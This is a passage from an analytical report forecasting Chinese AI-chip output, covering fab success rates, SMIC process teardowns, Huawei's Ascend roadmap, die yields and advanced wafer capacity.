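| Experienced operators | 5 of 6 | 75% | 48–95% |
| New operators on VerWey's list | 3 of 7 | 44% | 19–71% |
| New operators, with the four added | 3 of 11 | 31% | 12–53% |

The split between experienced and new operators matters more than the overall rate, although the two groups' intervals overlap. Some classifications are debatable. For example, YMTC grew out of XMC, which already ran a factory, and counting it as experienced would lower the estimate for new operators from 31% to 25%. A later deadline could raise the estimate, since stalled factories sometimes revive.

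The standard for "success" here is low. CanSemi meets it, even though it was still losing money and had negative gross margins when it sought a stock-market listing, according to *CanSemi IPO exposes strains in China's mature-node chip push* (Wang, 2026). It also planned to make chips at 130–180 nm, a technology far too old for AI. The record looks worse counted by planned wafers than by projects, because the failures on VerWey's list accounted for 685,000 of about 1.4 million planned wafers a month. Most of that failed capacity was Unigroup's.

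### How biased is the sample?

VerWey's list probably makes success look too common. An industry database is likely to include projects that suppliers take seriously, and several of the factories were within months of opening. HSMC was missing from the list even though Hubei province had named it a key project.

Adding only the failures found afterwards to the 2019 list overstates the failure rate, because the list also omits successes. SiEn, a chipmaker started by a co-founder of SMIC, is missing from it too, and Digitimes reported in 2025 that SiEn ran five factories.

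Other failures may never have made the news. An investor told 36Kr that local governments tend to absorb such losses and stop talking about them. If ten more newcomers had failed quietly, the estimate for new operators would fall to 17%.

The projects aren't independent. Cao, Lee and Unigroup were each behind two of the failures. Counting each pair once leaves three successes out of eight for new operators, which gives an estimate of 40%. A forecaster could reasonably start with a chance of success of about one in three for a new operator and three in four for an experienced one. The 90% intervals are too narrow because they assume independent projects and an unbiased list.

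In October 2020 the state planning agency warned that local governments were backing companies with no experience, technology or skilled staff, and promised closer supervision. That may have weeded out some of the worst projects, but failures continued. According to TrendForce, Woodson, a Shanghai start-up with registered capital of RMB 10 billion, filed for bankruptcy in June 2024.

### Does HSMC matter for SMIC?

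According to 36Kr, HSMC was a fraud run by people who knew nothing about chips. It seems unfair to count its failure against an established company that adds a production line. All three projects by experienced Chinese operators succeeded, which gives an estimated success rate of 80%. HSMC also makes little difference to the estimate for newcomers, which rises only from 31% to 36% without Cao's two companies.

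The useful questions about SMIC's expansion are when the new lines will open and how many of their dies will work. HSMC is the wrong comparison for SMIC, so it doesn't justify cutting SMIC's planned capacity by half.

The objection has limits because experience at one process node only partly carries over to the next, so a firm that has made 28 nm chips for years is closer to a newcomer when it tries 7 nm. HLMC planned to make both 28 nm and 14 nm chips at its Shanghai plant, but in 2025 Tom's Hardware still described it as intending to develop a process below 10 nm.

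Failed projects can also help established firms by freeing up staff and buildings. Chiang became vice-chairman of SMIC in December 2020, and one former HSMC engineer told the Post that most of his colleagues already had new job offers. Hua Hong gained a building in Chengdu.

### The factories linked to Huawei

The hard cases today are several factories around Shenzhen, close to Huawei's headquarters. TrendForce and heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* summarise a 2025 Financial Times investigation that used satellite images to follow three plants built in the Guanlan area since 2022. The newspaper linked one to Huawei, one to the toolmaker SiCarrier, which grew out of a Huawei laboratory, and one to the memory company SwaySure. Two contract chipmakers, Pengxinwei (PXW) and Pensun, have plants nearby.

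It is unclear who owns the supposed Huawei plant. Digitimes cited sources who thought it was probably SwaySure's. Huawei has rejected reports that it runs a network of state-backed factories, according to it-daily's *China’s Memory Manufacturing Push*.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues cited some reports that these factories could together out-produce SMIC in 2026. At the time, SMIC was still making all of Huawei's high-volume chips. The investment seems real, because Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022.

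An HSMC-style collapse is unlikely for these projects because Huawei has money and skilled engineers. Jinhua is a better warning, because Huawei and SwaySure are both on the Entity List, and a factory that can't buy spare parts or replace a foreign tool may never run well. SiCarrier's machines are meant to solve this problem, and Digitimes relayed a report that one SwaySure plant uses only SiCarrier tools. However, relying entirely on unproven tools is also risky.

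Public evidence that a factory is failing is also harder to find now than it was for HSMC in Wuhan. American Affairs reported that in May 2024 China's chip industry association warned insiders against giving technical information to the media and outside consultants. Satellite images can still show that a factory has been built, but HSMC also put up buildings before it failed.

SwaySure's newest project is the least certain. Li reported in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (July 2026) that Huawei, SwaySure and the government planned a memory plant in Shenzhen. The target is 140,000 wafers a month, starting at 28 nm, according to DIGITIMES's *華為傳進軍DRAM製造 深圳蓋12吋晶圓廠挑戰記憶體三雄* (2026). That is an older process than the 19 nm CXMT was aiming for in 2019. CXMT began in 2016 and started mass-producing its fifth-generation DRAM only in September 2026, according to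 Ma's *China's chip push gains momentum* (2026). SwaySure might move faster by hiring experienced people, but it is very unlikely to supply HBM by 2028.

The probabilities below are rough judgements that start from the one-in-three rate for new operators. Huawei's money and staff raise them, and the export controls and unproven tools lower them.

| Site | Volume production of any chip by end of 2028 | Volume production of Ascend dies or their memory by then |
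|---|---|---|
| PXW's two factories | 60% | 30% |
| Huawei and SiCarrier plants in Guanlan | 55% | 25% |
| SwaySure's earlier plants | 50% | 10% |
| SwaySure's new DRAM plant | 15% | 3% |

The last column is much lower because HSMC and Quanxin, the two newcomers that aimed directly at 14 nm or below, failed, and because a factory can succeed by making simpler chips.

These chances are correlated because the sites share a main customer, are exposed to the same sanctions, and probably use some of the same tools. If the chances for PXW and the Guanlan plants were independent, the probability that at least one would be making Ascend dies would be about 48%. Roughly 35–40% is more realistic.

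It is better to model a planned factory's success and failure separately than to add its average output to a central forecast. If a site plans 20,000 advanced wafers a month and has a 30% chance of delivering them, the average is 6,000, but the most likely outcome is zero. Modeling the two outcomes separately mostly raises the top of the range for logic dies. Finished chips would rise by less while memory is scarce.

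## Teardowns and product roadmaps

Teardowns, in which engineers take apart a chip that is on sale, give the best evidence of what SMIC can make. The chips examined have come mainly from Huawei phones, which shops sell openly, while Huawei's Ascend AI chips mostly go to data centres. Companies also publish roadmaps, which list planned products with dates and speeds. Roadmaps cover products years further ahead than teardowns can, but companies have an interest in sounding optimistic.

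### How engineers identify a process

Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones, at SemiAnalysis's laboratory. They photographed the bare logic die to see how Huawei had used its area and read the markings on the parts around it. One memory package had a CXMT part number and a packaging date in the 45th week of 2025.

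Markings don't usually reveal which process a factory used. The team therefore cut very thin slices through the die, looked at them from the side with an electron microscope, and measured structures that repeat across the chip:

- The gate pitch is the distance from one transistor's gate (the part that switches it) to the next.
- The cell height is the height of a standard cell, a small block of transistors that designers repeat in rows.
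- The metal pitch is the distance between neighbouring wires.

To get a transistor density, Ahmad and Wagner average two common circuits, a simple logic gate (weighted 60%) and a storage circuit (40%). Their published densities all fit a simple formula:

> density (million transistors per mm²) ≈ 1,474,000 ÷ (cell height in nm × gate pitch in nm)

They didn't give a density for N+2, SMIC's previous process, but the formula supplies one from their measurements.

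| Process | Cell height | Gate pitch | Density (million per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 252 nm | 63 nm | about 93 (calculated) |
| TSMC N6 | 240 nm | 57 nm | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113.4 |
| SMIC N+4 (projected) | 198 nm | 54 nm | 137.8 |
| SMIC N+5 (projected) | 170 nm | 53 nm | 163.6 |

These densities are for ideal blocks, and real chips are less dense. The Kirin 9030's largest cache, for instance, reaches 66% of the theoretical density of its memory cells.

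### SMIC's three generations

The first evidence of a 7 nm-class process at SMIC came from a bitcoin-mining chip. TechInsights, which sells teardown reports, announced the find in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, SMIC was selling these chips by July 2022 and perhaps a year earlier. Mining chips are a relatively easy first product for a new process because they need little dense memory.

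Analysts disagreed about whether this process, N+1, deserved the name "7 nm". In *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, Jones (2022) pointed out that its gate and metal pitches matched those of TSMC's 10 nm process and that its fins, the ridges of silicon that form the transistors, were further apart. But TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm* reported many similarities with TSMC's 7 nm process.

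Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023 with the Kirin 9000S, a processor made on SMIC's N+2 process. It used N+2 again for the Kirin 9010 and 9020. Export controls had aimed to prevent such a chip, but CSIS noted that SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, before the October 2022 rules. Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* describes N+2 as a reputed close copy of TSMC's N7.

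On 11 December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified the N+3 process in Huawei's Kirin 9030. N+3 has a density of about 113 million transistors per mm², some 22% higher than N+2, which appeared a little over two years earlier. Epoch AI puts the density of TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's Rubin chips, at about 224 million per mm².

Analysts disagree about where N+3's gain came from. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* reports TechInsights' view that fin and gate spacing barely improved. Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch 9.5% smaller than N+2's. The analysts may differ only over what counts as an improvement, but their measurements come from a few tiny samples.

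### How DUV prints such fine lines

A DUV machine can print lines about 80 nm apart in one exposure. N+3's fins are about 32 nm apart. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC gets there in three steps:

1. The factory prints a coarse set of lines 128 nm apart.
2. It coats them with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line, and then removes the original lines. Two thin lines now stand where there was one, and the spacing is 64 nm.
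3. It repeats the coating and etching on the new lines, which brings the spacing down to 32 nm.

Double patterning stops after the second step, and quadruple patterning goes on to the third. N+3 appears to need quadruple patterning for its fins and its lowest layer of wires, which are 32.5 nm apart. The next two wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nm, need only double patterning. The wires in the lowest layer of TSMC's N6 are farther apart, at about 40 nm.

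The method makes long parallel lines, so the factory needs extra exposures to cut them into useful shapes. If a layer needs three exposures instead of one, the same lithography machines can print that layer on a third as many wafers per day.

The extra steps also reduce yield. Each new pattern has to land within a few nanometres of the previous one, and a misplacement can cut a wire or join two wires. The coating and etching add their own defects. If twenty extra steps each ruined 1% of the remaining dies, about 82% would survive (0.99^20), before counting other losses.

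Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC's N+4 process would require quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer, and that moving to it would take longer and cost more than the move from N+2 to N+3. N+5 might require SMIC to run power wiring through the back of the wafer, a major change to the process.

### Is SMIC catching up or falling behind?

Tom's Hardware presented the N+3 measurements as a significant advance for Chinese chipmaking, though it did not consider the process competitive with the best from Intel or TSMC. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* ridiculed such coverage. It estimates that SMIC was four years behind in 2023 and is six years behind now.

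Much of the excitement was about N+3's tightest wires, which are closer together than the 36 nm of Intel's latest laptop processors, made on its 18A process. But Intel runs power through the back of the chip, so it has less need to pack the front wires tightly. N+3's overall density is 38% below that of Intel's densest 18A cells. Speed and efficiency also lag. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest phone core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5.

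The length of the lag depends on which chips an analyst compares. MERICS, a German research institute on China, counts from TSMC's first 7 nm process in 2018 to SMIC's phone chip and gets about five years. Using the bitcoin miner chip instead gives three or four. For N+3, Huawei's phone processors are a good basis for comparison. TSMC made one on its N5 process in 2020, and five years later SMIC's best process was still well short of N5, which is consistent with TechInsights' estimate of a six-year lag. N+4 would match N5's density. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend on N+4 in late 2028, eight years after TSMC's version, though a phone chip could come sooner.

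SMIC is improving, but the leaders are improving faster. SMIC's own improvement matters more for forecasting Chinese output because it determines how much computing power each wafer can provide. The lag matters for comparing that output with Nvidia's.

### What a teardown can't show

A teardown proves that SMIC made the chips examined, but it can't show whether SMIC made ten thousand of them or ten million. It also can't show how many dies failed, because failed dies aren't sold. A TechInsights analyst predicted "significant yield challenges" for N+3, in remarks that 3DTested reproduced, but he inferred this from the tight wiring and did not report a yield.

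Product sales can help estimate chip production volume. In 2023 CSIS cited projections that Huawei would sell about 40 million phones that year, roughly half with the new 7 nm chips. Even if sales fell well short of that, N+2 was clearly in commercial production. But the Kirin 9030 die is about 140 mm², so success with it is weak evidence that SMIC can make Ascend dies of 400 mm² or more at a good yield.

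Samples can also mislead in other ways. Some of the Mate 80 Pro Max phones that Ahmad and Wagner obtained had CXMT memory and others had Samsung memory, so a team with a single phone would have missed one of the suppliers. They also report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to HLMC at the government's direction, and dies from the two companies might look much alike. Chinese-branded chips may also contain dies made elsewhere, such as the TSMC logic dies in the 910C.

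Teardowns also arrive late. Chips made on N+1 may have been on sale for a year before TechInsights identified the process. N+3 was identified quickly, but Ahmad and Wagner didn't publish their measurements until June 2026. By then Huawei was already making the Ascend 950, which Epoch AI places on the same process. A forecaster who was 70% sure in November 2025 that N+3 was in production should have moved to about 99% in December, but should hardly have changed their estimate of 2026 output.

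### A Chinese EUV machine

SMIC would need far less repeated patterning if it had EUV machines. In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had built a prototype with parts from older ASML systems. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025), the government wants working chips from it by 2028, but 2030 is more realistic. Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* dates the prototype to early 2025. Asia Times describes a national project in which Huawei and the toolmaker SiCarrier help coordinate more than 3,000 researchers.

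The latest public evidence concerns only the EUV light source. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed one that produces 15 watts and that the company says has 90% Chinese components. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that mass production is three to five years away and identifies power and long-term stability as the main problems. Commercial machines use light sources of hundreds of watts, so each exposure at 15 watts would take well over ten times as long.

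The specialists Jo (2026) interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubted that China would have a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said that China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier but that he had yet to hear of it in mass production. Even in DUV, Chinese firms make about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

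ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, according to the Reuters text on SemiWiki, and the first commercial chips made with EUV came in 2019. China should be faster, because it knows the method works and has ASML machines to study. But even at three times ASML's pace, a prototype from early 2025 would lead to commercial chips in 2031. The chance that EUV adds to Ascend output by the end of 2028 seems to be about 1–2%.

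### Huawei's roadmap

In September 2025 Huawei announced release dates for four Ascend chips through 2028 (Caixin Global, 2025). A year later it split the third, the 960, into two versions and moved both to earlier dates, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The speeds below are for 4-bit arithmetic, in petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second).

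| Chip | Date given in 2025 | Latest date | Speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | In production since Q1 2026 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | Q4 2026 | 2 | 144 GB (also 96 GB) | 4 TB/s |
| 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | about 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | about 8 | — | — |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | about 8 | — | 14.4 TB/s |

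The 950 figures come from Epoch AI, and the 960DT's memory figure comes from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The speeds of the 960DT and 970 are based on Huawei's plan to double performance with each generation. The 960PR's speed is based on *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026), which reports that it is twice what was expected. The chip might not be twice as fast as expected at 8-bit arithmetic, which H100-equivalents measure.

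PR chips are for prefill, the stage in which a model processes its input. Prefill needs a lot of computing but less memory bandwidth. DT chips are for training and for decoding, the stage in which the model generates its answer piece by piece and has to reread data from memory constantly.

### Most of the gain is packaging

Huawei plans to make the 970 four times as fast as the 950, but SMIC's process can supply only a little of that gain. Epoch AI expects the 960 to stay on N+3 and the 970 to move to N+4, which it thinks will be about 20% denser. That would leave a factor of 3.3 (4 ÷ 1.2) to come from other changes.

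The 950's two logic dies total about 800 mm². If the 3.3-fold performance increase came entirely from extra silicon, the 970 would need nearly 2,700 mm², or six to seven of the 950's dies. Better circuit design and higher clock speeds could provide some of the increase, but Epoch AI still calls the plan largely a packaging roadmap. Larger packages are also harder to assemble.

If the Ascend 970 is four times as fast mainly because it contains 3.3 times as much silicon, each wafer provides only about 20% more computing power than before. A forecast that multiplies a constant number of Ascend chips by the roadmap's speeds would therefore greatly overestimate total computing power, unless SMIC also made far more wafers.

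The early launch of the 960DT is similarly weak evidence of higher output. The 288 GB of memory in one 960DT would be enough for three 950DTs with 96 GB each, which together would be about 50% faster. Switching to the 960DT while HBM is scarce could therefore lower Huawei's total computing power, although the new chip would suit large models better. The earlier date might mean that Huawei expects better memory soon.

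### LogicFolding

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic vertically. In May 2026 it announced LogicFolding, which splits a circuit across two dies and bonds them face to face with dense copper connections. The transistors stay the same size, but more of them fit above each square millimetre of the package. Some wires also get shorter, so the chip can run faster or use less power. For its first folded phone chip, due in 2026, Huawei reports 54% higher density and 41% lower power than before.

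Huawei calculates density by dividing the number of transistors in both layers by the area of one layer. Its figures rise from 155 million per mm² in 2025 to 238 million in 2026, 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031. Ahmad and Wagner, using the same measure as in their teardown, get 215 million for 2030 and 295 million for 2031. Huawei's method gives figures about 36% higher, so they are not directly comparable with TSMC's published densities.

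Epoch AI expects no folded Ascend until the 990 in 2030. Folding is easier to learn on phone chips because they are small and run cool. If 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. About half of two-layer phone chips would then work, compared with 1 or 2% of two-layer large chips. The two-layer figures are a worst case because they assume that the factory bonds dies without testing them first. Machines that pick out good dies before bonding exist, and export controls don't cover them.

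Huawei launched the Mate 90, the phone meant to carry the first folded chip, in October 2026. Ubergizmo's *Huawei Launches Mate 90 Series* (2026) mentions upgraded silicon, but a teardown is needed to confirm that the chip is folded. Any effect of folding on Ascend output in 2027 and 2028 is more likely to be negative, because each phone will use more of SMIC's wafers if Huawei keeps its phone chips the same size and adds a second layer.

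### Promises and deliveries

Huawei has clearly met one target on this roadmap so far. It promised the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI reports that the chip was in mass production by then. The 950DT is due this quarter. There is demand for it, since DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But Huawei has raised the price by 60% and blamed tight component supply, which suggests that early volumes will be small.

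An on-time launch is weak evidence of how many chips were made, and Huawei's statements about deliveries are a bit more useful. By September 2026, Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes, large systems of linked chips, based on the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each were the full 384-chip system, that would be about 384,000 chips. That total is compatible with Epoch AI's estimates, which imply that Huawei had made roughly 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025. But Huawei didn't give the number of chips in each supernode, and smaller systems would lower the total.

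One success in one attempt gives a probability of two in three under the rule of succession. That is a reasonable starting point for the 960DT, which stays on a process SMIC already runs but needs better memory. A fair guess is a 60% chance that Huawei starts shipping it by the end of June 2027. A 40% chance seems more realistic for the 970 shipping by the end of 2028, because it needs a new process and a much larger package. Even if the 970 launches on time in the last quarter of 2028, it will add almost nothing to that year's output.

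## Yield and wafer capacity reports

A teardown can prove that SMIC makes a chip, but not how many it makes. The supply of logic dies depends on how many wafers SMIC processes and how many working dies it gets from each one, and SMIC publishes neither figure for its advanced processes. Forecasters rely on leaks, analysts' models and company accounts, whose estimates of both figures differ by a factor of two or more. Differences in die size explain some of the variation in yield estimates.

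### How die size affects yield

Two standard approximations connect a wafer to its working dies:

> dies per wafer ≈ πr²/A − πd/√(2A)
>
> yield ≈ e^(−A × D)

A is the area of one die, and d and r are the wafer's diameter and radius (300 mm and 150 mm). The first formula divides the wafer's area by the die's area, then subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. D is the defect density, the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre. If flaws land at random, e^(−A × D) is the chance that a die has none.

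Take a die of 666 mm², about the size of the two in the Ascend 910C:

1. The wafer has room for 106 dies by area and loses about 26 at the edge, which leaves 80.
2. If 40% of those work, the wafer gives 32 good dies, and D is −ln(0.40) ÷ 6.66 cm², or about 0.14 per cm².
3. A 400 mm² die, the size in the Ascend 950, fits about 143 times. At the same defect density, 58% of these work.
4. The wafer now gives 83 good dies instead of 32.

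The Ascend 950 and 910C each need two dies, and one wafer supplies enough for 41 950s or 16 910Cs. Each 950 is slower, but a wafer of them provides about 21 H100e, compared with 13 for the 910C. Smaller dies therefore look like a sensible choice for a factory with many defects. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) makes the same case for Chinese designers in general, who can combine small dies through advanced packaging.

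The comparison overstates the 950's advantage because it assumes equal defect densities. SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, which needs more patterning steps than the 910C's N+2, and TrendForce describes N+2 as still SMIC's most stable process. Even so, a wafer of 950s would provide more computing power than a wafer of 910Cs unless the 950's defect density reached about 0.26 per cm², nearly double the 910C's in this example.

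The same formulas translate one product's yield into another's:

| Yield of a 666 mm² die | Defects per cm² | Yield of a 400 mm² die | Yield of a 140 mm² phone chip | Good 666 mm² dies per wafer | Good 400 mm² dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 38% | 71% | 16 | 55 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 49% | 78% | 24 | 70 |
| 40% | 0.14 | 58% | 82% | 32 | 83 |
| 60% | 0.08 | 74% | 90% | 48 | 106 |

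Flaws tend to cluster, which leaves some large dies without any. A version of the formula that allows for moderate clustering lowers the 58% in the example only to about 55%. The simple formula's error grows as the die sizes differ more. If a phone chip yields 70%, the simple formula predicts a yield of 18% for a 666 mm² die, while the clustered version predicts 27%.

### What people have reported

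Most of the published yields concern the 910C. In November 2024, Reuters cited a source briefed on the results who put the yield at about 20% for the 910C and about 50% for the older 910B, in a story carried by The Edge Malaysia (2024). Three months later, the Financial Times reported a yield close to 40% for Huawei's latest AI chips, according to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025). The newspaper's two unnamed sources also said the yield had doubled in a year, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C chip reportedly achieves yield rates equal to NVIDIA H100*.

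Banks gave lower yield estimates. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports that Mizuho estimated about 30% for the 910C. Morgan Stanley also expected 30% for SMIC's AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg figure of 20% for Cambricon's largest dies.

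Reports differ more on the yield of SMIC's "5 nm" process. Industry sources put it at a third of TSMC's, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025). A Chinese blogger claimed 60–70%, but Wccftech doubted this in *SMIC 5nm yields between 60 and 70 percent, claims tipster*, partly because Huawei's newest laptop processor still used the 7 nm process.

| Date | Origin | Product | Yield | What "yield" meant |
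|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Reuters, via The Edge Malaysia | 910C | About 20% | Fully functional chips |
| Nov 2024 | Reuters, via The Edge Malaysia | 910B | About 50% | Fully functional chips |
| Feb 2025 | Financial Times, via TrendForce | Huawei's latest AI chips | Close to 40% | Functional chips from the production line |
| Mar 2025 | Industry sources, via TrendForce | "5 nm" process, no product named | A third of TSMC's | Not stated |
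| May 2025 | Mizuho, via TechNode | 910C | About 30% | Not stated |
| 2025 | Morgan Stanley, via Wccftech | SMIC's AI chips | 30% by year-end | Usable chips per wafer |
| Dec 2025 | Bloomberg, via Tom's Hardware | Cambricon's largest dies | About 20% | Dies that meet their targets, including speed and voltage |
| Undated | Blogger, via Wccftech | "5 nm" process, no product named | 60–70% | Not stated |

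### Why the yields disagree

Die size alone could explain the gap between the highest and lowest yield figures. If the blogger meant phone chips, a 60–70% yield would correspond to only 9–18% for a die as large as the 910C's. Applying a reported SMIC yield of 65% to Ascend chips could therefore overestimate the number of good dies by a factor of four or more.

Some of the figures probably count dies and others count finished chips. Patel and colleagues say that the same TSMC dies could go into either a 910B or a 910C, so it is odd for one chip to yield 50% and the other 20%. Reuters' source may have been counting 910C packages. If half the dies work and a factory pairs them untested, both dies work in a quarter of the pairs, and an 80% packaging yield brings the total down to 20%. In volume production, Huawei would surely test dies before pairing them, and 40% of the original dies would then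 end up in working chips (50% × 80%).

The Financial Times published the same 40% figure three months later. The match may be a coincidence, but part of the reported doubling from 20% to 40% could come from a change in what people were counting, without any improvement at SMIC. It is also unclear which chips the newspaper's 20% figure for "a year ago" covered. The newspaper reported that Huawei made no 910Cs in 2024, so the figure presumably described the 910B or test batches. Tsai and Li nevertheless treat the whole series as 910C yields in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*.

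A designer can also switch off a faulty section of a die and sell the chip as a slower model. In the 40% example, another 37% of dies have exactly one flaw. If Huawei could sell half of those as a lower grade, 58% of dies would be usable, so reported yields of 40% and 58% could describe the same wafer.

Sources' interests are harder to adjust for. Huawei's staff have reasons to reassure customers, and people in the industry may prefer numbers that support their case for looser or tighter export controls. The banks' figures are estimates that may partly rest on the earlier leaks, so four reports near 30% would not count as four independent measurements.

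The Ascend line's reported profitability is only a weak check on the 40% yield figure. Reuters reported that chips need yields above 70% to be commercially viable, but that threshold assumes normal prices, and Huawei's customers have few alternatives. The Financial Times gave 60% as both Huawei's target and the industry norm.

Deliveries provide some firmer evidence that output fell short in 2024. ByteDance ordered more than 100,000 910Bs that year and had received fewer than 30,000 by July, according to Reuters. Either low yield or a shortage of wafers would explain this.

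For 910C-sized dies on N+2 at the end of 2025, a yield of 40% seems a reasonable central guess, with a 90% interval of 25–55%. Nobody has published a credible yield for the 950's dies on N+3. If N+3 has somewhat more defects than N+2, about half of the 950's dies would work.

### Three estimates of capacity

Capacity figures for "advanced" chips differ because analysts draw the line at different process nodes and include different companies.

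In September 2025, Patel and colleagues gave what they called a conservative estimate that SMIC could start 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In February 2026, Nikkei, as relayed by TrendForce, put China's advanced output at under 20,000 wafers a month, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* also reports a goal of 500,000 wafers a month by 2030.

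Shilov reports a third set of numbers, from UBS, in *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. They cover several companies and every process from 28 nm or 22 nm down.

| Origin | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 (year-end) | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Nikkei, via TrendForce | China, 7 nm-class and below | — | Under 20,000 (February) | 100,000 (goal for 2027 or early 2028) |
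| UBS, via Shilov | China, 22/28 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 | 50,000–60,000 or more | 150,000–160,000 (goal) |

The UBS figures for 2025 and 2026 make more sense as yearly additions to capacity than as total capacity, which is how Shilov reads them. UBS wrote of "combined capacity expansion". Adding capacity of about 40,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 55,000 in each of the next two years gives 150,000, the goal for the end of 2027.

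SMIC's own accounts support that reading. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that SMIC added about 50,000 wafers a month of 300 mm capacity in 2025 and would add about 40,000 in 2026, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026). The expansion is on schedule so far. SMIC's total capacity rose from 1.059 million wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 1.097 million in mid-2026, according to AnySilicon. These totals are in 200 mm equivalents, and a 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so SMIC added capacity for about 17,000 of the larger wafers a month in half a year.

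SMIC doesn't divide these additions by process node, and much of the new capacity is for older chips, so the totals are a ceiling on how much advanced capacity it is adding. Going from 20,000 advanced wafers a month to 100,000 would take 80,000 more, which is all that SMIC would add across all nodes in two years at its 2026 pace. SMIC therefore can't reach the goal alone unless it converts older lines. Hua Hong will contribute a little. It has begun 7 nm production and aims for several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, which cites Reuters.

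### Checking capacity against known chips

Adding up the wafers that SMIC's known customers used is another way to test the estimates. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million Ascend dies. At 32 good dies per wafer, that takes about 6,500 wafers a month, close to the 7,000 that Morgan Stanley estimated for SMIC's AI chips.

Phones probably took more wafers. Huawei said in October 2026 that it had shipped over 100 million products with its Kirin processors since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. If each contained a 140 mm² chip, the processors needed an average of about 7,000 wafers a month at an 82% yield, or about 12,000 at a 50% yield. Cambricon's big chips add little to wafer demand, because JP Morgan expected the company to get only 25,000–30,000 of them from SMIC in 2025, as 3DTested's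 *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports.

Together these customers used roughly 14,000 to 19,000 wafers a month, which fits Nikkei's figure much better than 45,000. Idle advanced capacity seems unlikely to explain the gap between this usage and 45,000, since SMIC ran its factories at 93.5% of capacity in 2025 and TrendForce reported that Cambricon faced a shortage of advanced wafers.

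The check misses customers who don't publicise their chips, and some Kirin products may use older processes. The 45,000 figure is also a year-end rate, so it should exceed the year's average. Even so, a gap of 25,000 wafers a month is hard to explain.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, according to TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%* (2025). Doubling from 20,000 wafers a month gives 40,000. Doubling from 45,000 would give 90,000, far more than Patel and colleagues themselves expected. A fair estimate for China's 7 nm-class capacity at the end of 2026 is 40,000 wafers a month, with a 90% interval of 25,000 to 65,000.

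### Equipment and buildings

Before a factory produces wafers, forecasts of its capacity rest mainly on equipment sales. Chinese toolmakers supplied only 9.6% of the equipment that factories in China bought in 2023 by CSIS's count, or 15% by Bernstein's, so foreign suppliers' accounts covered most of what Chinese chipmakers bought.

Sales to China by ASML and the leading American and Japanese toolmakers grew faster than their sales elsewhere between 2016 and 2024. CSIS attributes this mostly to stockpiling ahead of export controls. Patel and colleagues explain that Chinese firms had time to stockpile because Japan and the Netherlands often follow new American rules about six months late or not at all, and Japanese suppliers willingly filled rush orders in the meantime.

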